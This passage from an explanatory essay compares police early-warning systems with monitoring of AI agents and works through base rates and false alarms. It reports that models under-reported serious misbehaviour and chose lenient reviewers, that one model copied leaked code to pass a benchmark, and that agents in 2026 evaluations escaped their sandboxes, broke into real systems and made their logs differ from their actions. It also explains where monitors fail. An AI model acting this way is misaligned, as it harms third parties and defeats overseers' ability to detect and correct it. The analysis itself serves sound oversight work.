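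Readings of internal activity do not depend on what a model writes. A program examines the numbers that pass through the model as it works and looks for patterns associated with, for example, deception. However, such a pattern may appear because the agent is editing a novel about a fraudster or reviewing someone else's suspicious code. The program can recognise only patterns that researchers have learned to identify. A firm that rents its model over the internet usually has no access to the internal numbers, so for now this is mainly an indicator for developers.

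An agent could also report itself. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a self-reporting tool and tested them on 150 cases designed to elicit misbehaviour. Some cases contained a hint or a supposedly leaked answer to a science or mathematics problem, and others contained personal details that might bias the model's advice. A separate model judged which responses were misbehaviour and how severe it was.

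When reporting was optional, the four models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that warranted it. When the instructions required them to use the tool, they filed about 87 per cent as many reports as were warranted, and when their evaluation depended on using it, they filed 147 per cent as many. The extra reports concerned trivial or harmless behaviour. None of the models reported any high-severity cases under any of these instructions.

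Most of the models also preferred to report to an AI monitor over a human one. To find out why, Golchin and Wetter offered them an AI monitor and three ranks of human reviewer. The models divided most of their reports between the AI and the junior reviewer, and sent almost none to the lead reviewer. This suggests they chose reviewers for leniency, although their stated reason was efficiency.

These were short question-and-answer tests, and models may behave differently during long tasks with real tools. Still, a company should not treat the absence of a self-report as evidence of good conduct. Police departments face a similar problem with use-of-force reports, which depend on officers to record their own actions.

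### Finding behaviour that nobody listed

All of these indicators require someone to decide in advance what to look for. *Hodoscope* presents a way to search without making that decision first. It relies on the observation that misbehaviour is rarely spread evenly. A new model may have found a shortcut that older models never tried, or a flaw in one test may lead agents to misbehave there when they behave well in others. The tool therefore looks for actions that are unusually common in one group of agents.

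Once the tool has split the trajectories into single actions, a language model summarises what each one did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects, so that the same behaviour in two different projects gets nearly the same summary. Another model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, and the tool uses these to place every action on a two-dimensional map with similar actions close together. It then estimates how densely each group occupies each point *p* on the map. For a group *g* among *K* groups, the tool computes

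Δ<sub>g</sub>(*p*) = *f*<sub>g</sub>(*p*) − the average of the other *K* − 1 groups' densities at *p*

where *f*<sub>g</sub>(*p*) is the group's own density. If a new model has a density of 0.30 at some point and two older models have 0.02 and 0.04, the difference is 0.27. The map marks that region in red, and a person opens a few of the actions there and decides whether they are a problem.

In the Commit0 test, agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The map showed a cluster of searches through the project's history by one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The test's designers had left the original code in that history, and the model was copying it. After they fixed this, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models each lost about 12 points.

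The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehaviour. They did this on Commit0 and two other coding tests with known cheating, and averaged the results over ten trials:

| Test | *Hodoscope* | Same method without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
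| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The tool reduced the reviewer's work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reviewing in random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the tasks are unsolvable and an agent can pass only by cheating. In the other two tests, looking first at the most crowded parts of the agent's own map worked almost as well.

The method is limited as an early warning because it needs a suitable comparison group and loses much of its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. A single disastrous run may not form a visible cluster. Many differences between groups will be innocent, such as a model tending to find bugs in a different way. Finding the first case quickly helps the reviewer discover a new kind of misconduct, but it does not show how many cases the reviewer would still miss.

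A company can use what it finds this way to try to improve an ordinary monitor, but the results are mixed. The researchers added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the monitors' instructions and measured recall at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Recall rose from 36 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1 but fell from 86 to 58 per cent for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers suspect that the examples drew the stronger model's attention away from other forms of cheating. A company that adds a new indicator should check whether its monitor still catches the misbehaviour it caught before.

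### Activity that no monitor reads

Charnock and colleagues explain that running the strongest monitors on everything would be very expensive, so developers often apply cheap ones widely and save the strong ones for work they consider risky. Gaps appear when a company exempts some activity from monitoring or when its sorting rules send risky work to a weak monitor. For example, outside testers found that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of its work.

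Developers generally do not disclose how much of their internal agent activity they monitor. When they do, the meaning of the figure depends on what they counted. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside its monitoring of internal coding agents, but the same kind of monitoring did not run on the security evaluations that led to the July incident.

An accurate figure for monitoring coverage can still be falsely reassuring if the unmonitored work is unusually risky. Suppose that a company monitors all but 1,000 of its million agent runs, or 99.9 per cent. Serious misconduct occurs in one in 10,000 of the monitored runs but in one in 50 of the others, which include runs of experimental models with broad access. There will be about 100 cases in the monitored runs and 20 in the rest, so the unmonitored 0.1 per cent of runs will account for a sixth of the serious misconduct.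 Companies should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of work, particularly for agents with access to sensitive systems.

The logs may also be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the July incident. According to Charnock and colleagues, the two organisations estimated that about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because environments had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had also used techniques that made the recorded actions differ from the real ones.

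If a random tenth of the records were missing, investigators could estimate what it contained from the rest. But an agent that behaves strangely may be more likely to crash its environment or run until something stops it, leaving gaps in the records. The gaps would then be related to misconduct, as the errors were in the Chicago example, and the surviving logs would make the agents look better than they were. A company can reduce this risk by counting interrupted runs and comparing agents' transcripts with independent records, such as network logs.

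### Incidents that the developers first missed

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests of how well the companies' models could attack computer systems. For these tests, the companies had switched off some of the safeguards that protect released products. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software in the same test could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary deployment, but they show how a developer can miss serious misconduct in its own systems.

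In OpenAI's case, the agents were meant to be isolated, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

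OpenAI had monitored the models' reasoning mainly during internal coding work, and not during these evaluations. It calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective analysis. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation.

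But poor coverage explains only part of the delay. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Another alert followed an outage in early July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was.

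Different people at the company had thus seen several of the relevant signs at different times, but nobody had put them together. The Christopher Commission had made a similar criticism of the Los Angeles police 35 years earlier.

Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to review its past evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

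Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed the three incidents. If each had occupied a single run, a reviewer who read a random 1 per cent of the transcripts, about 1,410 runs, would have had a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of them. A reviewer who read half the transcripts would have had an 87.5 per cent chance of finding at least one incident, but only a 12.5 per cent chance of finding all three.

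In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses the episode to question Anthropic's argument that its automated monitoring would reveal a model that had gone badly wrong. His criticism is fair for these evaluations, since the transcripts existed and Anthropic did not notice the intrusions until it went back to look. It is less decisive for a model that misbehaves persistently across many kinds of work, because monitors would have many more chances to catch it.

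The incidents were also difficult to recognise from the agents' actions alone. Anthropic later explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In a test of hacking skills, a successful attack looks like good work, much as a police use-of-force report may describe a proper arrest. These attacks were serious because the targets were real, and a monitor could have established that more reliably from network records than from anything the models did or wrote.

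## Turning indicators into flags: thresholds, peer comparisons and risk scores

A department with good records still needs a rule for deciding which officers to review. Most count events and compare the total with a threshold. Some adjust for the number of arrests an officer makes or compare officers with their colleagues, and a few use a statistical model trained on past cases. Tests in San Francisco, Charlotte and Chicago suggest that trained models do better than thresholds, but most of the officers the models flag have no recorded misconduct in the following year or two.

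### Counting events in a window

Worden and colleagues found little agreement on where to set a threshold. The most common rule in their survey, used by 51 agencies, flags an officer for three complaints in twelve months, while eight agencies use three complaints in three months. They also studied six departments closely and gave them pseudonyms. "Brewster" flags an officer after two complaints in twelve months, but "Oriskany" requires three in three months.

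The length of the window matters as much as the number. Suppose that one officer averages one complaint a year and another averages three, and that the complaints arrive at random. Their chances of a flag in any given year are:

| Officer's average | Three complaints in the calendar year | Three complaints in any calendar quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 8% | 0.9% |
| Three a year | 58% | 15% |

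The quarterly rule separates the two officers more sharply. It is about 18 times as likely to flag the riskier officer as the other, compared with seven times for the yearly rule. But the quarterly rule fails to flag the riskier officer in most years.

Departments must also decide how often to count. A rolling count, updated continuously, may flag the same officer several times for mostly the same events. A quarterly check avoids this, but officers and managers told Worden and colleagues in interviews that an officer who needs help might then wait 90 days or more for it.

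A threshold gives only a yes or a no, whatever the time window. An officer with three complaints gets the same flag as one with nine, so the department can't tell from the flags whom to see first.

### Adjusting for arrests and colleagues

A simple count also ignores exposure, meaning how often an officer is in situations where force or complaints can arise. "Potsdam", another of the six departments, tries to correct for this by flagging officers who use force at least once for every five arrests over six months, or whose ratio of force to arrests is at least three times the shift average.

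Ratios are unstable when the numbers are small. Suppose officers typically use force in one arrest out of 20. An officer who makes five arrests in six months then has a 23 per cent chance of using force at least once, and a single use is enough to reach the 1:5 limit. An officer who makes 50 arrests in six months would need ten uses of force, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 periods. Requiring a minimum number of arrests before applying the limit would reduce the problem. The gamma–Poisson formula used earlier for complaints would also reduce it, with arrests in place of years.

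The assumed ratio is close to Potsdam's actual ratio of uses of force to arrests. The 11 officers who received an intervention there in 2014 had averaged 4.6 uses of force and 85 arrests a year over the previous two years, or about 1:19. Matched colleagues who received no intervention had averaged 4.4 uses of force and 80 arrests, or about 1:18, so the ratio hardly distinguished the two groups, at least over that period.

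"Chester" compares officers with others in the same unit and shift. It gives each kind of event a weight, adds up each officer's points and calculates the group's mean. It flags officers whose totals are one standard deviation above that mean and who have events in a second category. It also flags officers with a sustained complaint.

Suppose ten officers on a night shift have 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7 and 12 points. The mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation is 3.4, so a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean is 6.7, and the officers with 7 and 12 points are flagged. If one of the officers with 3 points had 12 instead, the cut-off would rise to 8.5, and the officer with 7 points would no longer be flagged, despite having behaved no differently. A peer comparison can therefore miss an officer because their colleagues are worse. On a well-behaved shift, it may flag someone who is only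 slightly less careful than the rest.

Choosing peers is difficult too. Worden and colleagues note that exposure varies between beats even within one precinct and shift. They consider peer comparisons and ratios better in principle than simple counts, but knew of no evidence on how well either predicts misconduct.

### How accurate thresholds were in San Francisco and Phoenix

San Francisco's police used overlapping thresholds. The system flagged an officer for any new shooting or weapon discharge, for three uses of force in three months, and for three complaints in six months or four in twelve. It also counted ten kinds of event together, including lawsuits, collisions and vehicle pursuits, and flagged an officer with five in six months or six in twelve.

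The Center for Data Science and Public Policy checked whether each flagged officer had an adverse incident in the following twelve months. Between January 2016 and mid-2017, 941 alerts remained after a sergeant had screened them, and 61 of these (6.5 per cent) were correct. The 941 alerts concerned 385 officers, of whom 32 (8.3 per cent) had an adverse incident.

These figures probably make the thresholds look worse than they were. Internal investigations in San Francisco take about a year, so many incidents that followed the later alerts were still under investigation when the centre did its analysis. For the period to January 2017, for which the outcome data were reliable, the centre counts 57 correct alerts out of 658, or 8.6 per cent. Only four of the 283 later alerts were counted as correct. Precision was almost the same in an earlier phase of the system, from 2010 to early 2015, when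 165 of 1,946 alerts were correct.

The number of alerts tripled after the department began, in January 2016, to treat pointing a firearm at someone as a use of force. This indicator accounted for 76 per cent of the alerts that reached supervisors, but only about 5 per cent of those alerts were correct, compared with 14 per cent of the others. Dropping it would have more than doubled the system's precision but also reduced the number of at-risk officers it found.

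The department asked whether better thresholds would solve the problem, so the centre used past data to choose new events and cut-offs, then compared the old and new rules in each quarter of 2016. When both raised the same number of alerts, the new rules made 66 correct identifications over the year, against 56 for the old ones. But to match the old rules' correct identifications in each quarter, the new rules needed 602 alerts over the year, the same number the old rules had raised. The problem therefore seems to be the use of simple thresholds more than the particular numbers San Francisco had chosen.

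Phoenix's thresholds also did badly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System*, Katz, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 Phoenix officers employed between 2016 and 2020, and found that none of the indicators and thresholds had a "predictive validity" above 4 per cent. They used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot recall against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. A ROC curve is usually summarised by the area under it (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen officer who later commits misconduct scores higher than a randomly chosen officer who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent.

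The study's abstract does not define the measure behind Phoenix's 4 per cent, but precision and recall are the most likely candidates. It can hardly be an AUC, because a system with an AUC that low would rank officers almost perfectly backwards, and reversing the list would make it an excellent predictor. If the figure is precision, at least 96 per cent of the flags were wrong; if it is recall, each threshold missed at least 96 per cent of the officers who later behaved badly. Either result would be poor, but the figure cannot be properly compared with San Francisco's 8.3 per cent without knowing which one it is.

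### Training a risk score

A trained risk score starts from cases whose outcomes the department already knows. Suppose a department picks 1 January 2012 as a cutoff date. For each officer, it records what it knew by then as numbers called features, such as arrests in the past six months or uses of force over a career. It also records whether the officer had an adverse event during 2012. A program searches these records for combinations of features that tended to precede adverse events, and uses them to score officers at a later date. The department can then check the scores against which officers went on to have adverse events.

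*Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (Carton, Helsby and colleagues, 2016) used 432 features from Charlotte-Mecklenburg's records to predict which officers were at risk. The features covered complaints, force reports, training, conditions in the neighbourhoods officers patrolled, and stressful calls such as suicides and domestic violence. The best-performing method was a random forest of 50 decision trees, each of which sorts officers through a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. The researchers trained each model only on data from before the period it had to predict.

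An adverse event was a sustained complaint, a use of force that investigators found unjustified, or one of several other breaches, including preventable vehicle accidents and injuries. Their comparison with the department's existing thresholds covers 1,509 officers:

| | Existing thresholds | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 667 | 475 |
| Correct flags | 43 | 48 |
| False flags | 624 | 427 |
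| Precision | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Recall | 52% | 58% |

The model raised 12 per cent more correct flags and 32 per cent fewer false ones. But it still flagged almost a third of the officers, and nine out of ten of its flags were wrong.

*Early Intervention Systems: Predicting Adverse Interactions Between Police and the Public* (Helsby, Carton and colleagues, 2018), a later article by the same team, reports a different result, with 75 per cent more correct flags and 20 per cent fewer false ones. The Council on Criminal Justice cites these larger figures. One possible reason for the difference is the cut-off, since a department that flags more of the officers on a ranked list will find more true cases but also raise more false alarms.

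A different cut-off cannot fully explain the later gains, though. Applied to the counts in the table, those gains would mean about 75 correct flags and 499 false ones. The model would flag 99 more officers than before, and 27 per cent of them would be true cases. But only 10 per cent of the officers above the original cut-off were true cases, and officers further down a sensible ranking should be less risky. Helsby and colleagues must therefore have used a better model or made the comparison on different data. Percentage gains also depend on how badly the old system did in the period tested, so the counts in the table are more informative than either pair of percentages.

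The Chicago centre later built a similar model for San Francisco. It tried 1,400 versions and chose one that listed the 50 highest-risk officers every three months. Between January 2015 and January 2017 this model would have flagged 266 officers, of whom 55 (21 per cent) had an adverse incident within a year. The centre compares this with 8 per cent for the existing thresholds, but the two figures cover different periods. Excluding 2015, 16.4 per cent of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 8.6 per cent of the thresholds' alerts.

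Even this comparison is biased towards the model, because it raised only 250 alerts against 658, and a short list of the riskiest officers should be more precise than a long one. The centre also reports that the model found two to three times as many at-risk officers with the same number of alerts, which is better evidence of an advantage. But the centre chose the model because it had done well on this same history, so it would probably be less accurate on new cases. The centre recommended a pilot to check the results.

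### What a model adds to counting complaints

In the largest of these tests, Stoddard and colleagues used 113,768 yearly records of Chicago officers from 2010 to 2018. Each record covered the officer's complaints, force reports, arrests and attendance over the previous one, two and five years, and the officer's assignment and experience. The on-duty model predicted whether an incident in the next two years, such as excessive force or a wrongful arrest, would lead to a sustained complaint against the officer. Such an incident followed 1.9 per cent of the records.

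The researchers split the officers at random into three groups, trained a model on two of them and used it to score the third, so that no model scored an officer whose record it had been trained on. They rotated the groups until every officer had a score, and repeated the process ten times with new groups. The model's AUC was 0.752, which means it ranked an officer with later misconduct above one without it about three times out of four. That AUC is slightly higher than those of some tools that courts use to predict whether defendants will be rearrested or miss a hearing. A separate model for off-duty misconduct had an AUC of 0.682.

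Of the 1 per cent of officers with the highest on-duty scores, 12.3 per cent had a sustained complaint in the next two years. Flagging more officers raised recall but lowered precision:

| Officers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Top 5% | 8.4% | 22.2% |

If the department flagged 5 per cent of its officers, it would look at about 632 a year, and 53 of them would have a sustained complaint within two years.

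These results may somewhat overstate how well the models would work in live use. The test split the data by officer but not by year, so a model scoring an officer in 2012 could have been trained on other officers' records from 2016. A department can train a model only on past records. The change in Chicago's investigations in 2017 showed that a model trained on earlier records can miss many of the officers whom a model trained on later records would flag.

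Stoddard and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, which ranks officers by their total complaints over the past two years and flags the top 5 per cent. Its recall was 16.4 per cent, about a quarter lower than the model's. They estimate that a department could set up such a ranking for around $500,000, while a full model might cost up to $5 million. The ranking is especially attractive for small departments, because the trained models became much less accurate when the researchers cut Chicago's data down to the size of a smaller force.

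The model's advantage seems to come mainly from its additional data. A model trained on complaint records alone had a recall of 16.1 per cent, no better than the simple ranking's. A model with only 30 features, mostly counts of several kinds of past events, reached 21 per cent. A department would therefore gain more from adding force reports, attendance and assignments to its complaint records than from applying a sophisticated method to complaints alone.

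A model can also be accurate on average but treat some groups unfairly. Stoddard and colleagues checked for this by flagging the top 2 per cent of officers and comparing the results by race. The off-duty model flagged 3.6 per cent of Black officers and 1.4 per cent of white officers, but almost the same share of those flagged had a later off-duty complaint (25.4 and 24.4 per cent respectively). The flags therefore predicted recorded complaints about equally well for both groups. But if people complain more readily about Black officers, the model will reproduce that bias and still pass this test. The researchers found no sign of such bias in the share of off-duty complaints that investigators sustained, which was about 28 per cent for flagged Black officers and 29 per cent for flagged white officers.

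### Single events and patterns

Worden and colleagues have a more basic objection to trained models. Early intervention systems are meant to find officers with a pattern of problem behaviour, but the Charlotte model predicts whether an officer will have at least one adverse event. An officer in a dangerous assignment may be likely to have one without showing any pattern. Another officer may be rude or heavy-handed for years without committing a violation that investigators can prove. Worden and colleagues accept that the model predicts adverse events as accurately as the data allow, but suspect that this outcome "might not be the right target".

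Some of Carton and colleagues' own results support the objection. Their definition of an adverse event includes preventable vehicle accidents, so correctly predicting one counts as a success for the model. They also tried to predict which dispatches (calls to which an officer responds) would end in an adverse event, using 929 that did and 8,361 that did not. Facts about the dispatch, such as its type and urgency, predicted the outcome about as well as all the information combined. Without those facts, predictions based on the remaining information about the officer and the place were no better than chance.

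But an officer's habits could matter a great deal over a year even if they have little effect on any single dispatch. In Charlotte, about one dispatch in 10,000 ended in an adverse event. If a bad habit doubled this risk, the chance of at least one adverse event over 1,000 dispatches would rise from about 10 to 18 per cent.

The Chicago results also weaken the objection. Officers with many minor events were more likely to have a later sustained complaint than officers with one proven violation, so a model that predicts single events will mostly flag officers who already have a pattern. When Stoddard and colleagues counted a wider range of later misconduct, they found it in 30 to 40 per cent of the officers flagged by either of their models, so many flags that look false under a narrower definition of misconduct were not entirely mistaken.

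This does not help with officers whose misconduct is never proven. They appear as harmless in the training data, so the model may learn to give low scores to others with similar records. A department could instead train its model to predict repeated complaints of any kind, but the model would then tend to flag busy officers. The best option may be to use the risk score for serious misconduct and let supervisors refer other officers directly.

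### Flagging AI agents

A fixed rule for an agent works much like a police threshold. A firm might flag any command that reads a password file outside the task's folder, or any run with three denied permissions within 20 steps. Such rules are easy to run, and a reviewer can see why one raised a flag. But they catch only behavior that someone thought to specify. *Hodoscope* used strict rules to identify known kinds of cheating, such as editing a test file, and acknowledged that agents may have misbehaved before the first action that matched a rule.

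An AI model can instead read the whole trajectory and grade how serious the behaviour is. Boston and colleagues propose four grades, adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic finding halts the work, a critical one goes to a person, a marginal one goes into a pool that is sampled occasionally, and software handles a negligible one. In the password example, a grader might rate the agent's use of an employee's login as critical, and a harmless attempt to open a locked folder as negligible.

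A severity grade is unreliable if the finding behind it is wrong. In their test, Boston and colleagues built suggested severity levels into the monitors instead of using AI graders. Of the 243 critical findings, 220 came from one monitor that checked whether the system had processed every document. It raised a finding on every run because the simulator had counted hidden files created by a Mac as documents. If people had reviewed all the critical findings, they would have spent nine-tenths of their reviews on this counting error.

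An AI grader might have spotted the mistake, but AI graders have weaknesses too. Boston and colleagues cite research in which language models agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but were swayed by the order and length of the answers they compared. A grader that agrees with people about which of two answers is better may still be poor at recognising rare misconduct. A company should ask a grader for two separate judgements: how likely the suspicion is to be right, and how serious the behaviour would be if it were, because a single severity score could hide a small chance of a disaster or exaggerate a doubtful one.

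Peer comparison also applies directly to AI agents. A firm can compare a deployment's rate of denied permissions with the rates of deployments doing similar work, and express the gap as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations from the mean. Boston and colleagues use a *z*-score of 2 as the threshold for flagging most measurements. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of normal cases would exceed that threshold by chance.

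When they compare whole runs, they leave the run in question out of the mean and standard deviation. Suppose nine deployments average four denials per 100 runs, with a standard deviation of one, and a tenth deployment has nine denials per 100 runs. Measured against the other nine, the tenth has a *z*-score of 5. If the firm includes it in its own comparison group, the score falls to about 2.5, because the tenth deployment raises the mean to 4.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.8. Chester's method would also improve if it left each officer out of their own comparison group, although other badly behaved colleagues could still hide a moderate case.

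Including each member in the mean and standard deviation it is compared with can disable a monitor in small groups. In a group of ten, no member can then have a *z*-score above 3, however extreme it is. Boston and colleagues used groups of about ten documents when they compared documents within a run, and set one timing monitor to flag scores above 3. That monitor could not have flagged anything in a group of ten, and it raised no findings in 220 runs.

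Peer comparison has another weakness when applied to agents, because many deployments run the same model version, whereas police officers on the same shift are different people. If an update makes all the agents mishandle passwords, none will stand out. The firm also needs to compare them with an earlier version or a fixed threshold.

None of these methods will necessarily notice a slow deterioration, because each run or week may look acceptable by itself. Factories have long dealt with this problem by accumulating small deviations, using a method called a cumulative sum. If *x*<sub>t</sub> is the number of events in week *t*, the running score is

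*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − *k*)

and the system raises a flag when *S* reaches a limit *h*. The allowance *k* usually lies between the normal rate and the rate the firm wants to detect.

Suppose a deployment normally has one minor event a week and the firm wants to detect a rise to three. It sets the allowance *k* to 2 and the threshold *h* to 4. If the next four weeks bring 1, 3, 4 and 3 events, the score is 0, 1, 3 and then 4, and the system raises a flag in the fourth week. A rule that flags five events in one week would have missed the change. During quiet weeks the score falls back towards zero, so old events gradually stop counting. These settings work only if the workload stays about the same, so a firm whose agents do twice as much work one week should double the allowance for that week.

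The accuracy figures for the police methods come from real officers, but the published tests of these agent methods are more artificial. Boston and colleagues used synthetic audit documents and no production data. *Hodoscope* used coding tests and deliberately did not measure precision or recall, because its tool is meant to suggest actions for a person to inspect, not to classify them. OpenAI's count of about 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of trajectories comes from real use but doesn't measure accuracy. To calculate precision, a company would need to record how many of its alerts reviewers confirmed. To estimate recall, it would also need people to read a random sample of the trajectories its monitor did not flag.

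## Base rates, false alarms and missed cases

Most of the officers the police departments flagged had no recorded misconduct afterwards, whichever method the departments used. This is mainly because serious misconduct is rare, though ambiguous indicators and crude thresholds also contribute. Even a small error rate across thousands of harmless cases produces more false flags than there are true cases. Companies that monitor AI agents face a harder version of this problem, because they look for a handful of serious cases among millions of runs.

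### How the base rate limits precision

Suppose that a system examines *N* cases. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, it flags *Npr* true cases and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* harmless ones. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

It is often easier to work with the ratio of true flags to false ones:

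true flags / false flags = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *r*/*f*

The first factor depends only on how common the misconduct is, and the second on how well the system separates true cases from harmless ones.

Stoddard and colleagues had records for about 12,640 Chicago police officers a year, of whom 1.9 per cent, or 240, went on to have a sustained on-duty complaint within two years. The model flagged the 5 per cent of officers with the highest predicted risk, or 632 officers. Its recall was 22 per cent, so about 53 of the flags were correct, a precision of 8.4 per cent. The other 579 flags were for officers without a sustained complaint. There were 12,400 such officers, so the false positive rate was 4.7 per cent.

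There is one true case for every 52 harmless officers overall, and one for every 11 among the officers the model flags. This almost fivefold improvement is useful, but true cases are so rare that most flags are still wrong. Even if the model had found all 240 true cases with the same number of false flags, its precision would have been only 29 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct at the actual recall, the number of false flags would have to fall from 579 to 53.

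More common kinds of misconduct are easier to flag precisely, even with a worse model. About 5 per cent of Chicago's officers had an off-duty complaint in the two-year period. The off-duty model ranked officers less accurately than the on-duty one, and when it flagged the top 5 per cent, it included only 19 per cent of the officers who had off-duty complaints. But about 19 per cent of its flags were correct, more than twice the share for the on-duty model.

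### Ten serious cases in ten million runs

Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million trajectories, ten of which contain serious misconduct. All the numbers in this example are invented. Its monitor has a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which would be excellent in most published tests. The monitor flags nine of the ten serious cases, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless trajectories, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct.

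Tests of monitors rarely reveal this problem because they include plenty of misconduct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) introduces a set of about 6,200 transcripts to test whether monitors detect an agent carrying out a harmful request from a user or a hidden instruction in a tool's output. Half of the transcripts in the main set of user requests are harmful, as are two-thirds of those with hidden instructions. If half the cases are harmful, a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false positive rate has a precision of 90 per cent. With one serious case in a million, it would raise about 111,000 false flags for every true one.

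Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid scores that depend on the base rate and report recall at a fixed false positive rate of 10 per cent. This is a sensible way to compare monitors, but a company with 10 million trajectories could not use that setting, because it would produce a million false flags.

A monitor with a high AUC can still perform badly at low false alarm rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activity. One predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output, with an AUC of 0.92. But when its threshold was set to keep false alarms at 5 per cent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 19 to 20 per cent on the test cases.

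Part of the gap arises because the AUC compared single attempts at a task, while the threshold applied to sets of ten, where one harmless attempt above the threshold was enough for a false alarm. False alarms accumulate in the same way over the steps of a run. If a monitor checks each step separately and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of *n* steps is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 40 per cent for ten steps and 87 per cent for forty, a common length for a coding task. To keep the rate at 0.1 per cent for a forty-step run, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless step in 40,000.

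This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If a harmless quirk sets off the monitor at every step of some runs and at no step of others, the false positive rate per run stays at 5 per cent. A company therefore can't calculate the rate per run from the rate per step, and has to measure it on whole runs.

### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy for thousands of false flags is a second, more careful check. Suppose the company in the example adds one that keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones. About eight true flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.09 per cent to about 7.5 per cent, close to that of the Chicago model. But the second check also discards some true flags, so overall recall falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

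These figures are generous compared with those of a real system. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, its first-stage monitors flagged about 1 per cent of the internal traffic they processed, and the second stage discarded 95 per cent of those flags. At the same rates, 10 million trajectories would produce 100,000 flags, of which 5,000 would remain after the second stage. Anthropic then uses a summarising tool to pick out the few dozen that its researchers read each week.

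The second stage also helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. A company might test it on ordinary trajectories and find that it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of them. But in deployment it receives only trajectories that the first monitor has already flagged. Suppose that a fifth of the 10,000 false flags come from authorised security exercises, which both monitors flag as break-ins. The second stage then keeps all 2,000 of these and 80 of the other 8,000, so the eight true cases are among 2,088 flags.

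At 15 minutes per flag, the difference in reviewers' time is large:

| Arrangement | Flags to review | True cases among them | Hours of review | Hours per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 10,009 | 9 | 2,502 | 278 |
| Second stage with unrelated errors | 108 | 8 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Second stage that repeats a fifth of the false flags | 2,088 | 8 | 522 | 65 |

The first arrangement would occupy more than one full-time reviewer for a year, while the second would take one person less than a week. Fifteen minutes may also be too little time to review a long run. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the agent actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

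A second stage of screening does not always improve precision. The Center for Data Science and Public Policy found that a sergeant's screening in San Francisco cut the alerts from 1,333 to 941 but removed correct and incorrect alerts in equal proportion, so precision stayed at 6.5 per cent.

Sorting flags by severity can also save time. Boston and colleagues sent people only their monitors' critical findings, which cut the number to review by a factor of 43. But most of those findings came from one counting error, so sorting by severity did not make the remaining flags reliable.

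Shared mistakes also matter when a company tries to raise recall by running two monitors and reviewing whatever either one flags. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of serious cases, together they miss only 1 per cent when their misses are unrelated, but they still miss 10 per cent when they miss the same cases.

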